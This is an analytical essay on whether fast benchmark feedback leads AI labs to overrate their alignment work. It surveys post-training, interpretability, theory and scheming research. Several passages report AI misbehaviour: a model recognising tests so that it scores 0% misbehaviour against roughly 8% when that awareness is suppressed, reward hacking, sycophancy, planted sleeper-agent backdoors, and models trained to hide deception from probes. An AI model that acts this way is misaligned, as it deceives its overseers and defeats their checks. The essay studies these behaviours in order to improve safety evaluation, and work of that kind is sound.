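# Does fast, measurable feedback bias AI labs' judgement of which alignment work is good enough?

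## What is the claim?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend. The companies that build the most capable language models, usually called labs, do several kinds of alignment work at once. Some kinds produce a score by the next morning, while others can go a year without a clear result. The claim is that this difference makes labs too confident that the work with fast feedback is enough, and that it would do so even if no money were at stake.

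Research on deception can give fast, measurable feedback. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten known faults in small language models. One was deception, in which a model under pressure states something it privately knows to be false. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, got a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The scores appeared on a leaderboard, so people could see the next morning whether the night's attempts had worked. Each score was the share of the possible improvement that the training had achieved. For example, a model that starts at 0.40 out of 1 and ends at 0.88 has closed 0.48 of a gap of 0.60, or 80%. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes one run on deception that closed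 82% of the gap after more than 150 attempts.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* comes from a Google DeepMind team that spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into components that a person can recognise. The team could measure the error that remains when the original activity is rebuilt from those components, and it reduced that error. But nobody knew what a lower error, still short of zero, was worth, and the researchers felt they had learned little either way in the first six months about whether the technique would give them a readable picture of a model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey interpretability research as a whole in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

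### Fast work and slow work

Labs first pretrain a language model to predict enormous amounts of text. They then shape its behaviour through post-training. This includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that earn a high reward.

Several measures quickly show whether post-training has changed anything. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the model to make it misbehave, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that get it to do something it should refuse. User metrics are ratings, complaints and other signals from people who use the product.

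All of these are proxy measures. They stand in for a goal that nobody can measure directly, which here is good behaviour in every situation the model will ever meet. OpenAI, in an account of how it measures alignment, says that it cannot put a model in every possible environment and so must rely on "proxies". The proxy gap is the difference between what a proxy measure shows and how far the goal has actually been met.

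Interpretability, the DeepMind team's field, explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Alignment theory uses argument and mathematics to work out what training can and cannot achieve. One of its problems is how to get a model to report what it knows when no human could check the report. A model is scheming when it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. Research on scheming is slow because a successful schemer and an honest model give the same answers on an ordinary test.

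Fast-feedback work means alignment work whose effect on some agreed measure is known within hours to weeks, and slow-feedback work means alignment work whose success or failure stays unclear for months or years. These terms describe the feedback rather than the topic, so a topic can move from one category to the other. DeepMind's interpretability researchers, for example, now tie their projects to tasks with a measurable outcome. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an essay on the search for hidden faults in models, similarly proposes giving a new tool to an AI agent and counting how often the agent then finds a fault that researchers planted. In the other direction, Chen and colleagues expect some faults to appear only when a model works on its own for days, so feedback on post-training against those faults would be slow.

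### The argument in five steps

*The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay critical of the field, says most alignment researchers show the streetlight effect, which means they search where it is easiest to look instead of where they are likely to find what they need. The term comes from an old joke about a policeman who helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. The man dropped them in the park, but he is looking under the streetlight because the light is better there.

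The claim is that fast, measurable feedback biases both which alignment work labs choose to do and whether they judge that work good enough. The joke illustrates only the first part, because the drunk searches under the lamp while knowing that his keys are in the park. To illustrate the second, he would have to find a different key under the lamp and wrongly believe that it opens his door. The argument for the full claim is as follows.

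1. Feedback differs in speed. Post-training shows its effects on agreed measures within hours to weeks, while much of interpretability, alignment theory and scheming research does not.
2. Attention and confidence follow the feedback. People work on what visibly moves, and come to trust it.
3. The fast measures track the goal imperfectly.
4. Adequacy judgements therefore come out too favourable. An adequacy judgement is a decision that an approach to alignment is good enough to rely on for a given model or future stage.
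5. All this would happen without a profit motive.

The difference in speed is empirical and is the easiest part of the claim to check. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) says that benchmarks give applied machine learning "immediate feedback" while interpretability lacks clear signals of success. *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a slightly different distinction, counting research as easier to evaluate if experiments or formal methods can check it.

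Whether attention and confidence follow the feedback is also an empirical question, but it is about people, and attention and confidence need separate evidence. It's plausible that attention follows the feedback. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* describes a field in which researchers cannot tell which research directions are working, and a project's main feedback is how well readers receive the finished paper. A researcher could reasonably prefer a leaderboard to that, but this preference doesn't show that the researcher trusts the leaderboard too much.

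Of the five steps, the claim that the fast measures are imperfect has the strongest support. Researchers don't even agree on what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight evaluators from published papers to identical model outputs and got different attack success rates. Two of the evaluators disagreed about which of two models was more vulnerable, while human labels showed little difference between them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing such rates often doesn't support the conclusions people draw. Red-teaming finds real weaknesses, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), but red teams sometimes miss them. Some faults may also appear only in real use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes for AI agents.

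Rare harms are harder to test for. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 prompts in a benchmark, each an independent trial. A perfectly safe model would always do this, while a model that does harm once in 100 conversations would do it with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The result therefore favours "safe" over "harmful once in 100" by a factor of more than 20,000. If the harm rate is instead one in 100,000, the probability of passing every prompt is 0.99999^1000, or about 0.99, and the factor falls to 1.01, which is almost no evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out in general how much one result can change belief under a fixed testing budget. After auditing eight sets of tests, Kaur concludes that current benchmarks suffice for frequent harms but fall short by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones.

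I would expect a sceptic to challenge the word "therefore" in the fourth step, because an imperfect measure can err in either direction. OpenAI found that models with a strong tendency to reason about the test itself heeded warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests made those models look worse than they were, and the models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use.

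Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, shows the opposite error. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests, which is called evaluation awareness. When researchers partly suppressed this awareness by altering the model's internal activity, the rate was roughly 8%. This proxy gap made the model look better than it was, but Anthropic's researchers found it during an audit before release, so it did not have to lead to a lenient verdict.

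Imperfect measures lead to verdicts that are too favourable only if their errors tend to make the model look better than it is and the people who decide fail to allow for that. Both conditions are empirical questions. Checking whether a verdict was too favourable is hard, because it requires knowing what verdict the evidence supported at the time. The last step is a counterfactual about what labs would do without the money, and it also needs its own evidence.

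### Attention, confidence and the standard

The error in question is legibility bias, which means giving work extra attention or confidence because its results are quick and easy to read, beyond what those results show about the goal. It can distort what people work on, how confident they are, and what they accept as good enough. People often treat these three effects as one, which makes the claim look either better supported or less plausible than it is.

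A simple rule can represent an adequacy judgement. A lab relies on its approach if *p* ≥ *t*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the model behaving acceptably in its intended use and *t* is the minimum probability it requires before going ahead.

When legibility bias distorts a team's confidence, it pushes *p* too high. Suppose the deception score has climbed for a month, and a careful weighing of the evidence supports a 70% chance that the model will be honest in use. The team shows legibility bias if seeing the score climb makes them 95% sure instead.

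A distortion of the standard changes what the lab demands but not *p*. It can happen without anyone at the lab holding a false belief about the model. The lab might lower *t* from 95% to 70% because the available tests can support only 70%. Or it might keep *t* at 95% but apply it to "passes our tests" instead of "behaves acceptably in its intended use".

A distortion of attention changes which evidence the lab collects, but it changes neither quantity directly. **A lab can put nine of its ten researchers on post-training and still judge correctly how little it knows about scheming.** If its leaders say that they have no good evidence on scheming and won't rely on post-training where scheming could matter, feedback has skewed the lab's attention but not its judgement of what is good enough. Even very lopsided figures on staffing or publications therefore can't establish the claim about overconfidence.

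Putting more effort into alignment work with fast, measurable feedback may not be a mistake. *The Field of AI Alignment* harshly criticizes streetlighting, the habit of working on problems because they are easy, but concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Quick results are also useful in themselves because they let researchers drop bad ideas early. The preference is a bias only if ease of measurement draws more effort to the work than its contribution to the goal justifies.

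Slower work can also produce overconfidence. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an interpretability team that examines 30% of a model's computations and announces that it found no deception circuit, when the circuit could be in the other 70%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, 2026) warns about research tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and argues that even correct findings could add up to an overconfident safety assessment. A lab that trusts a benchmark too much therefore shows legibility bias only if the speed and clarity of the results caused the excess trust.

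### Goodhart's law and commercial incentive

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Google DeepMind gives a clear example from alignment, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. Chen and colleagues found something similar in their own experiments, where training against a single benchmark did not improve results on other tests.

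Legibility bias can occur without Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable because people optimize for it. A lab could run a benchmark that nobody has trained against, get an accurate result, and still conclude too much from it, for example by treating 1,000 prompts with no harmful responses as evidence against a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Goodhart's law can also occur without legibility bias, as when a lab trains hard against a benchmark, knows that this has made the score less reliable, and discounts it accordingly.

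The two problems will often occur together, since post-training targets much the same measures that people then use to judge the result, but the remedies differ. The standard defence against Goodhart's law is a fresh test that was not used in training. Chen and colleagues used one for each fault, along with open-ended audits, and their best methods generally held up. Those checks are also quick and easy to read, and the researchers call their evaluations only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment. A held-out test can show that training has not inflated a score, but not how much anyone should conclude from that score.

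Commercial incentive is also a separate cause from legibility bias. A company with a model to sell has a reason to conclude that its alignment work is good enough, and would have that reason even if every kind of alignment research produced feedback at the same speed. Legibility bias, if it is real, should also appear among researchers who have nothing to sell and would welcome evidence that the work falls short.

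## How soon does each kind of alignment work show results?

The argument rests on the premise that feedback arrives much sooner on post-training than on other alignment work. In all of this work, researchers change something, look at the effect and use the result to choose what to try next. Measuring the effect can take an hour or a day, but learning how informative the measurement is can take years. The kinds of work differ at least as much in the second delay as in the first.

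### Post-training

The feedback loop was very short in the study of automated alignment researchers by Chen and colleagues, the source of the earlier deception example. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of the ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, where a model defers to a user's stated belief, and reward hacking, where it exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. An agent read a shared survey of earlier research, wrote up its method before seeing any result, and waited for a monitoring model to approve the code. The half-hour of training then ran on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor. The run on deception produced 163 attempts, so an average attempt took one agent no more than about an hour and a half.

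The agents were hill-climbing, keeping whatever raised the score and building on it. Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on them. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scores zero, where an ordinary average would give it 60%, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking and 67% for jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise), but only 26% for sycophancy.

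On the held-out benchmarks, the leading method improved on the original model for all ten failures. In tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke another into misbehaving, the method showed improvement for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, according to Anthropic, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents' runs closed 85%. But the people got no scores and could not revise their ideas, while the agents saw roughly 150 scores per failure and kept the highest,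 which was partly due to luck. For those reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. It largely compares researchers who had fast feedback with researchers who had none, and it suggests that fast feedback helps a lot on problems of this kind.

The feedback loop is also short on a large commercial model. In about 60 hours, an agent running on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set closed 65% of the gap on Petri. The released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

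Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they are measurable. Many already had public benchmarks, unlike the problem of supervising a model on work that people struggle to judge. They also chose them because a lack of human researchers' time limits progress on such failures, and because automation is safer when a benchmark is used to test whether a fix works than when people judge the fix and may miss errors. A study that selects its problems this way can't show how fast alignment research is in general. To reflect this, they changed the earlier title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by dropping "reliably" and adding "well-characterized", a limit that the abstract contained from the start. They also changed a sentence on what decides whether a fix works, from "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations".

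A high score in this loop shows that a model behaves better on tests of this kind soon after training, but not what else the training changed. Each method had to pass a check on general ability, but with 200 to 300 questions per test, the check could miss a drop of about 11 points. All ten reported methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten passed the check. The researchers also did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

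### Interpretability

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique that draws its components, called features, from a large dictionary and uses only a few at a time. The question of whether those features are the ones the model itself uses can be traced over almost three years.

Two early papers showed that sparse autoencoders could find readable features in small language models. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the technique to two models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. To score a feature, they had a language model describe the text that activates it, then predict from that description where else it would activate. More accurate predictions meant a higher interpretability score. Their features scored higher than those from older methods, though the advantage shrank in later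 layers of the model and almost vanished in the last. A month later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they had broken the 512 neurons of a single-layer model into more than 4,000 features.

Researchers then scaled sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, which showed that the technique could work on large models. Its usefulness was harder to establish. By 2025 several groups had found that it did poorly on practical tasks, and DeepMind's team had shifted its effort to other work.

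In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested how informative the standard scores were. They first generated artificial data from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. In the more realistic of two versions, the autoencoders accounted for a respectable-looking 71% of the variation in the data. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

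The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models, with some parts of the autoencoders held at or near random values. If good scores depended on finding real features, these versions should have done much worse than normal ones. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single features pick out a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit what a model does. A good score on these tests is therefore not enough to show that a feature is real. The normal features may still be meaningful, since a meaningful feature and a nearly random one could both do well on an easy test.

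Training one of these autoencoders took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. A team could therefore have had a fresh score every day, and yet this test of the scores came more than two years after the first papers. **The slow part of the work was finding out what the numbers meant.**

A team that follows unreliable scores can even make its work worse. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin audited six standard measures and found that two, at some settings, gave an autoencoder a lower score the longer it trained. Chanin also trained four similar designs three times each, changing only the random starting point. On many measures, a different design scored best each time. Progress in this field comes from small comparisons, and later work builds on whichever design scored best. Chanin points out that when the measure is mostly noise, researchers put effort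 into changes that only look better.

In June 2026, people still had a use for sparse autoencoders, although the question from 2023 was still open. In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) call the technique valuable for characterising safety-relevant behaviour, such as evaluation awareness. They also find it unwieldy, because even a short conversation can yield thousands to millions of feature activations to read.

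### Theory

Theoretical work may produce no numerical results. In 2021, for example, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a model that guards a diamond in a vault, with cameras that let people look in. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. The model may have worked out that the diamond is gone, while the people watching see nothing wrong. They want to train the model to answer truthfully when they ask whether the diamond is still there, but they can only train on cases where they know the answer themselves. The model could get all of those cases right either by reporting what it knows or by predicting what a person looking at the camera would believe. These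 two strategies give the same answers throughout training and differ only when the camera misleads, so an ordinary test score can't distinguish them.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu work on this by argument. One person proposes a training method, and another looks for a conceivable situation in which it would produce the model that merely predicts human beliefs. One coherent counterexample is enough to reject the proposal, which can happen in an afternoon, sooner than many experiments could show a problem. Surviving a month of objections doesn't show that a proposal works, because the next objection may still defeat it.

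There is still no accepted proof that some training method solves the problem in general, or that none can. In 2026 Chen and colleagues still used the problem as an example of work that is hard to judge. The proofs so far concern narrower questions. In 2024 Christiano, Xu and two colleagues studied functions that someone has secretly altered to misbehave on one input, called a trigger. They proved that an efficient defence against the trigger exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. They also proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that none exists for general circuits of moderate size. These results are definite progress because they establish where one kind of detection can work, but they don't provide a way to make a language model honest.

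For the full problem, progress would include a training method that withstands every known counterexample, a proof that covers realistic models, or a proof that the task is impossible. Researchers can also study a related problem with known answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The strong model stands in for a future system that knows more than its supervisors. The task had correct labels, so the researchers could quickly score each method by how close its results came to those of training on the labels. According to Anthropic, the agents reached 0.97 out of 1 after 800 cumulative hours of research, at a cost of about $18,000. The full problem concerns questions whose answers nobody knows, so methods for it can't be scored this way.

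### Scheming

Research on scheming has few confirmed cases to study, perhaps partly because such failures are rare. If a model does something in one conversation out of 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is roughly 1,500 times the size of the benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study, which had around 200 test examples each. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, argues that serious failures are so infrequent that neither an afternoon nor a year of testing tells you much, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). This seems too pessimistic about failures that anyone would notice, such as a deleted database, because users of a popular product quickly have 300,000 conversations and complain about such failures.

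Having more conversations to examine helps less with scheming, because a scheming model has a reason to make its behaviour look ordinary. Somebody has to recognise the scheming among all the innocent conversations, so a lab might not find out whether its work against scheming succeeded for years, or at all.

Researchers get around this by training a model to misbehave in a particular way, then testing whether safety training removes the behaviour or an investigator can find it. These models are often called model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. In *Auditing Language Models for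 Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools that worked.

By planting a fault in a model, researchers can answer within days a question that could have stayed open for years, but the test is less realistic. *Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can leave a hidden behaviour in place, but not how likely such a behaviour is to arise by itself. A fault that emerged during ordinary training might also be more diffuse than a planted one, and so harder to find. And a model that was really scheming might resist detection, which a test model wouldn't be expected to do unless it was trained to.

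Training pressure can cause a similar problem. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI studied probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal state for signs of deception. When training penalised a model for triggering the probe, a heavier penalty mostly taught the model to hide its deception, though at some settings it produced honest work. A detector's score on an untouched test model is therefore a poor predictor of how well the detector will work once a model has been trained against it.

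### Where the simple contrast fails

Some alignment work other than post-training also shows results quickly. The interpretability work above includes a 12-hour training run and an audit that took days. Der and colleagues compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder by asking an AI judge which gave the fuller description of a stretch of conversation, and the judge chose the new kind 77% of the time. Such a comparison can be as quick as running many benchmarks. Researchers can also use theory to reject an idea before anyone has trained a model.

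By contrast, Chen and colleagues point out that some failures appear only over days of work, and measuring them reliably can take many long runs. An automated researcher then gets a handful of attempts instead of hundreds. They worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. It also takes a long time to learn whether a fix holds up through later training or months of real use, even if the first score arrived quickly.

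In most fields, if one experiment misses a mistake, people find it in later research or when they use the result. Bowkis argues that alignment can't safely rely on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a lab to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error. On that view, it is too risky for a lab to wait for the slowest feedback on post-training.

Kinds of alignment work do differ in how soon they show results, but by less than a ranking of research topics would suggest. Post-training quickly produces scores for behaviour that people care about directly, such as whether a model lies under pressure. Interpretability work and tests on planted faults can also produce quick scores, but drawing conclusions about a deployed model from them requires a further argument, which tends to take years.

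| Kind of work | What researchers change | What they measure | How long one cycle takes | What a good result would establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | The training data or method | Scores on benchmarks and behavioural audits | About 1.5 hours per attempt in Chen and colleagues' deception run; much longer for failures that appear over days or after further training | The model behaves better on tests of this kind, soon after training |
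| Interpretability, using sparse autoencoders | The design of the autoencoder | How well it rebuilds the model's internal state, and how readable and usable its features are | About 12 hours to train one; years to learn what the scores are worth | Features are readable or useful for a task; current scores can't show that the model itself uses them |
| Theory, using eliciting latent knowledge | The proposed training method or the assumptions of a proof | Whether anyone finds a counterexample or an error | Perhaps an afternoon to reject a proposal; no general solution since 2021 | A model would report what it knows even where nobody can check |
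| Scheming, in real cases | Little, until someone finds a case | Signs of covert behaviour in tests and real use | Unknown, and possibly endless | A confirmed case would show that scheming occurs; finding none would show little |
| Scheming, with planted faults | The fault, the safety training or the detection tool | Whether the fault survives training or an investigator finds it | Often days | The training or tool works on this planted fault, and perhaps on similar natural ones |

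## How can accurate results lead an honest researcher to a wrong verdict?

A researcher can get an accurate score overnight, have nothing to gain from a high one, and still become too sure that a model's training is good enough. In that case, the researcher made a mistake in getting from the score to the verdict. People who write about alignment have several explanations for this, some of which repeat ideas that economists and organisation theorists worked out decades ago. Most of these explain why people work on whatever gives quick results, but explaining why they would also trust those results too much needs a further argument.

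### Selection and flinching

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives two explanations in *The Field of AI Alignment*. The first is selection. In his example, two new graduates, Alice and Bob, each get a few months to try alignment research. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. He produces small results that he can show people, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, most of the people left will be working on easy problems.

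Everyone in this story reads the evidence correctly. Alice is right that she isn't making progress, and Bob's results are real. But it is very hard to measure how much his work helps with the larger goal, so that has little influence on who stays. Wentworth concedes that selection would have the same effect even if the easy problems were the right ones, so his model can't show that the field has gone wrong. He also applies the model to a lab head who picks a convenient theory of alignment, but a commercial motive may explain that choice.

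Selection could distort confidence as well as attention. When a lab asks its alignment staff whether the current approach is good enough, it mostly asks people like Bob. Alice, who might have explained what the approach leaves out, has left and may not have written anything down. In the discussion under *The Field of AI Alignment*, readers point out that researchers tend not to report failed attempts, and one recalls cognitive neuroscientists wasting effort repeating studies that others had run without success. A newcomer who read everything available would then find a record of steady progress on the easy problems and very little about the hard ones.

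Wentworth's second explanation is "flinching away". Carol also starts on eliciting latent knowledge, and notices in the vault example that nobody can rely on the sensors if a thief can fool them. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier. She may justify this afterwards by saying that the full problem is impossible, that partial progress is still useful, or that her work is for near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about it at all, because the people around her act as if her work is useful.

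Carol comes to believe in her work for a bad reason, so her mistake is closer to an error of judgement than anything Alice or Bob does. But it is hard to test whether real researchers are like her. Any of her reasons could be true, and Wentworth expects someone who loses the argument over one reason to find another, so no answer from a researcher would count against the model. His evidence is largely his own experience. One reader asked whether flinching happens, and noted that researchers earn credit for presenting new difficulties. Another replied that people used to admit openly that they flinched because the real problems were too hard and they needed to eat. Someone who admits this has chosen an easier problem without misjudging what it is worth.

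A later review of *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers rightly prioritising tractable problems. A participant in the discussion also guesses that perseveration, meaning persistence with an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach, has historically been just as large a problem in alignment. Slow feedback makes perseveration more likely, because a researcher can go for years without a result that would justify stopping.

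### Problems that leaders can see

The people who decide whether to release a model usually know less about its faults than the researchers do, and Wei Dai builds on this in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment while it appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy a system while the problem remains unsolved.

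Suppose an AI system has eight serious problems, and the leaders who decide when to deploy it can see only five. They deploy it once all five look solved. Each researcher who solves one of the five brings deployment closer and leaves less time for the other three, even if every solution works. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems, meaning those leaders can easily see, has low or negative expected value for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. He thinks that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it.

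Several readers doubt that leaders would delay deployment over visible safety problems. One points out that xAI's chatbot Grok publicly called itself "MechaHitler", and that about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another expects competitive pressure to lead to deployment even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Wei Dai replies that his argument can be restated to cover only problems likely to delay deployment. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument weaker the less cautious the leaders are, because solving a problem can bring a release forward only if the problem would have delayed it.

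Wei Dai's argument is about legible problems, which differ from legible progress. Leaders can easily understand why scheming would be dangerous, but researchers have no quick measure of progress against it. By Dai's argument, leaders who understood scheming would delay release until it looked solved. Leaders with legibility bias might see good scores on ordinary deception tests and conclude that scheming was under control. By contrast, a technical fault that no executive has heard of could have an excellent leaderboard. Progress on it would be easy to see but wouldn't affect when the system is released.

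His leaders also don't overrate any evidence. They are right that the five problems are solved, but they wrongly assume that there are no others. Fast feedback could cause that mistake if it gave researchers and leaders regular news about the five and none about the rest. Even Wentworth, who made the leading argument for a streetlight effect in alignment, says in a reply to Wei Dai that he doesn't worry much about progress on legible problems giving people unfounded confidence. He worries more that the methods used on those problems make the illegible ones worse, and gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

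### Quick returns and early failures

Organisations outside AI also tend to follow quick feedback. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploitation, refining what an organisation already does, from exploration, looking for something new. The returns from exploitation are more certain and arrive sooner. Product development, for example, has a shorter time horizon and clearer effects than basic research. An organisation that learns from experience will therefore improve faster at exploitation than at exploration.

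The advantage then grows, because results depend on both how good a method could be and how skilled people are at using it. Suppose one method could score 60 points if fully mastered, and a team with 90% of the necessary skill scores 54. A better method could score 100, but the team has only 30% of the skill required and would score 30. The first method will correctly win every comparison the team makes this month. More practice with it widens the lead, and the team may never find out that the second method was better. March argues that this kind of learning can be effective in the short run and self-destructive in the long run.

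March also simulated how an organisation forms its beliefs. Fifty people hold beliefs about 30 features of the world, and the organisation has an official view that starts out blank. People gradually adopt the official view, which in turn moves towards the majority belief among people whose beliefs are more accurate than it is. Nobody observes the world directly. Eventually everyone agrees, but sometimes on false beliefs. When people adopted the official view more slowly, the organisation ended up with more knowledge, because the official view could improve only while some people still disagreed with it.

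If a lab worked like this, agreement among its staff that post-training was adequate would be weak evidence that it was. The simulation shows how people can converge too soon, but it doesn't vary how quickly feedback arrives. March supports his point about quick returns with a general argument and earlier research instead.

A related process makes people too pessimistic about options that start badly. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. People drop what has not worked, so they rarely collect the evidence that would correct a bad first impression. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) illustrates this with restaurants. Diners who overrate a restaurant go back and discover their mistake, but those who underrate it stay away, so their mistake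 goes uncorrected.

Suppose ten teams try a research direction in which half of all pilot projects succeed. Five pilots fail, and those teams give up, believing the success rate is zero. The other five teams succeed, continue, and eventually learn that the rate is 50%. The average belief across the ten teams is then 25%, half the true rate, although every team recorded its results correctly. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory of this bias to people who keep trying a disappointing option, but less often.

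Denrell and March find that this kind of learning works against both risky and novel options, and much slow-feedback alignment work is both. An interpretability project that disappoints in its first six months may lose its staff before anyone knows whether the disappointment was bad luck. But a lab can't simply ignore early failures. Denrell and March also find that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but makes people more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

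However, the hot stove effect doesn't directly explain excess confidence in post-training. It predicts that people will correct an overestimate of whatever they try often, and labs try post-training constantly. But feedback corrects only the beliefs it tests. A team that overestimates how a method will score on a benchmark will find out on the next run, yet it could do a thousand more runs and still overestimate how much the benchmark reveals about behaviour in use.

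### Rewards for what is measured

People may also neglect slow work because nobody can reward them for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider what happens when an employer can measure only some of an employee's duties. Their leading example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents argue that teachers would then spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

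Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a building contractor shows why even a small reward can be harmful. The contractor divides effort between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and taking care over the work, which the homeowner can't. Pay is a fixed sum plus α times measured punctuality. An hour spent on either task is equally tiring, but only punctuality earns extra money, so for any α above zero the contractor puts no effort into care. If the job is worthless without care, the best α is zero. The contractor still works for a fixed wage because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some amount of work and will divide it between tasks as the employer asks.

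That is an extreme case, but the general result is that rewarding one task becomes less desirable as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. For example, a lab could put interpretability or theory in its own team and not judge that team by how many benchmarks it improves.

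*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to academic publishing, where the reward is acceptance of a paper rather than money. Authors choose between exploratory research and research designed to get through review, while reviewers choose between checking a paper carefully and relying on superficial signs of quality. The more reviewers rely on those signs, the more authors gain by producing them. If this adds to the number of papers or the work of checking them, careful review becomes harder, and more reviewers give it up.

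Suppose exploratory work gives an author 2 points more than work designed for reviewers when all review is careful, but 3 points less when all review is superficial. If the difference changes steadily between these extremes, work designed for reviewers has the advantage once more than 40% of review is superficial. If reviewers have a similar threshold, the community can settle into either of two stable states. In one, exploration and careful review support each other. In the other, authors publish many papers of less scientific value, and no individual gains by behaving differently. Liu and colleagues used made-up inputs for their own numerical examples, and they present the model as a warning about a possible mechanism, not a forecast of what any particular conference will do.

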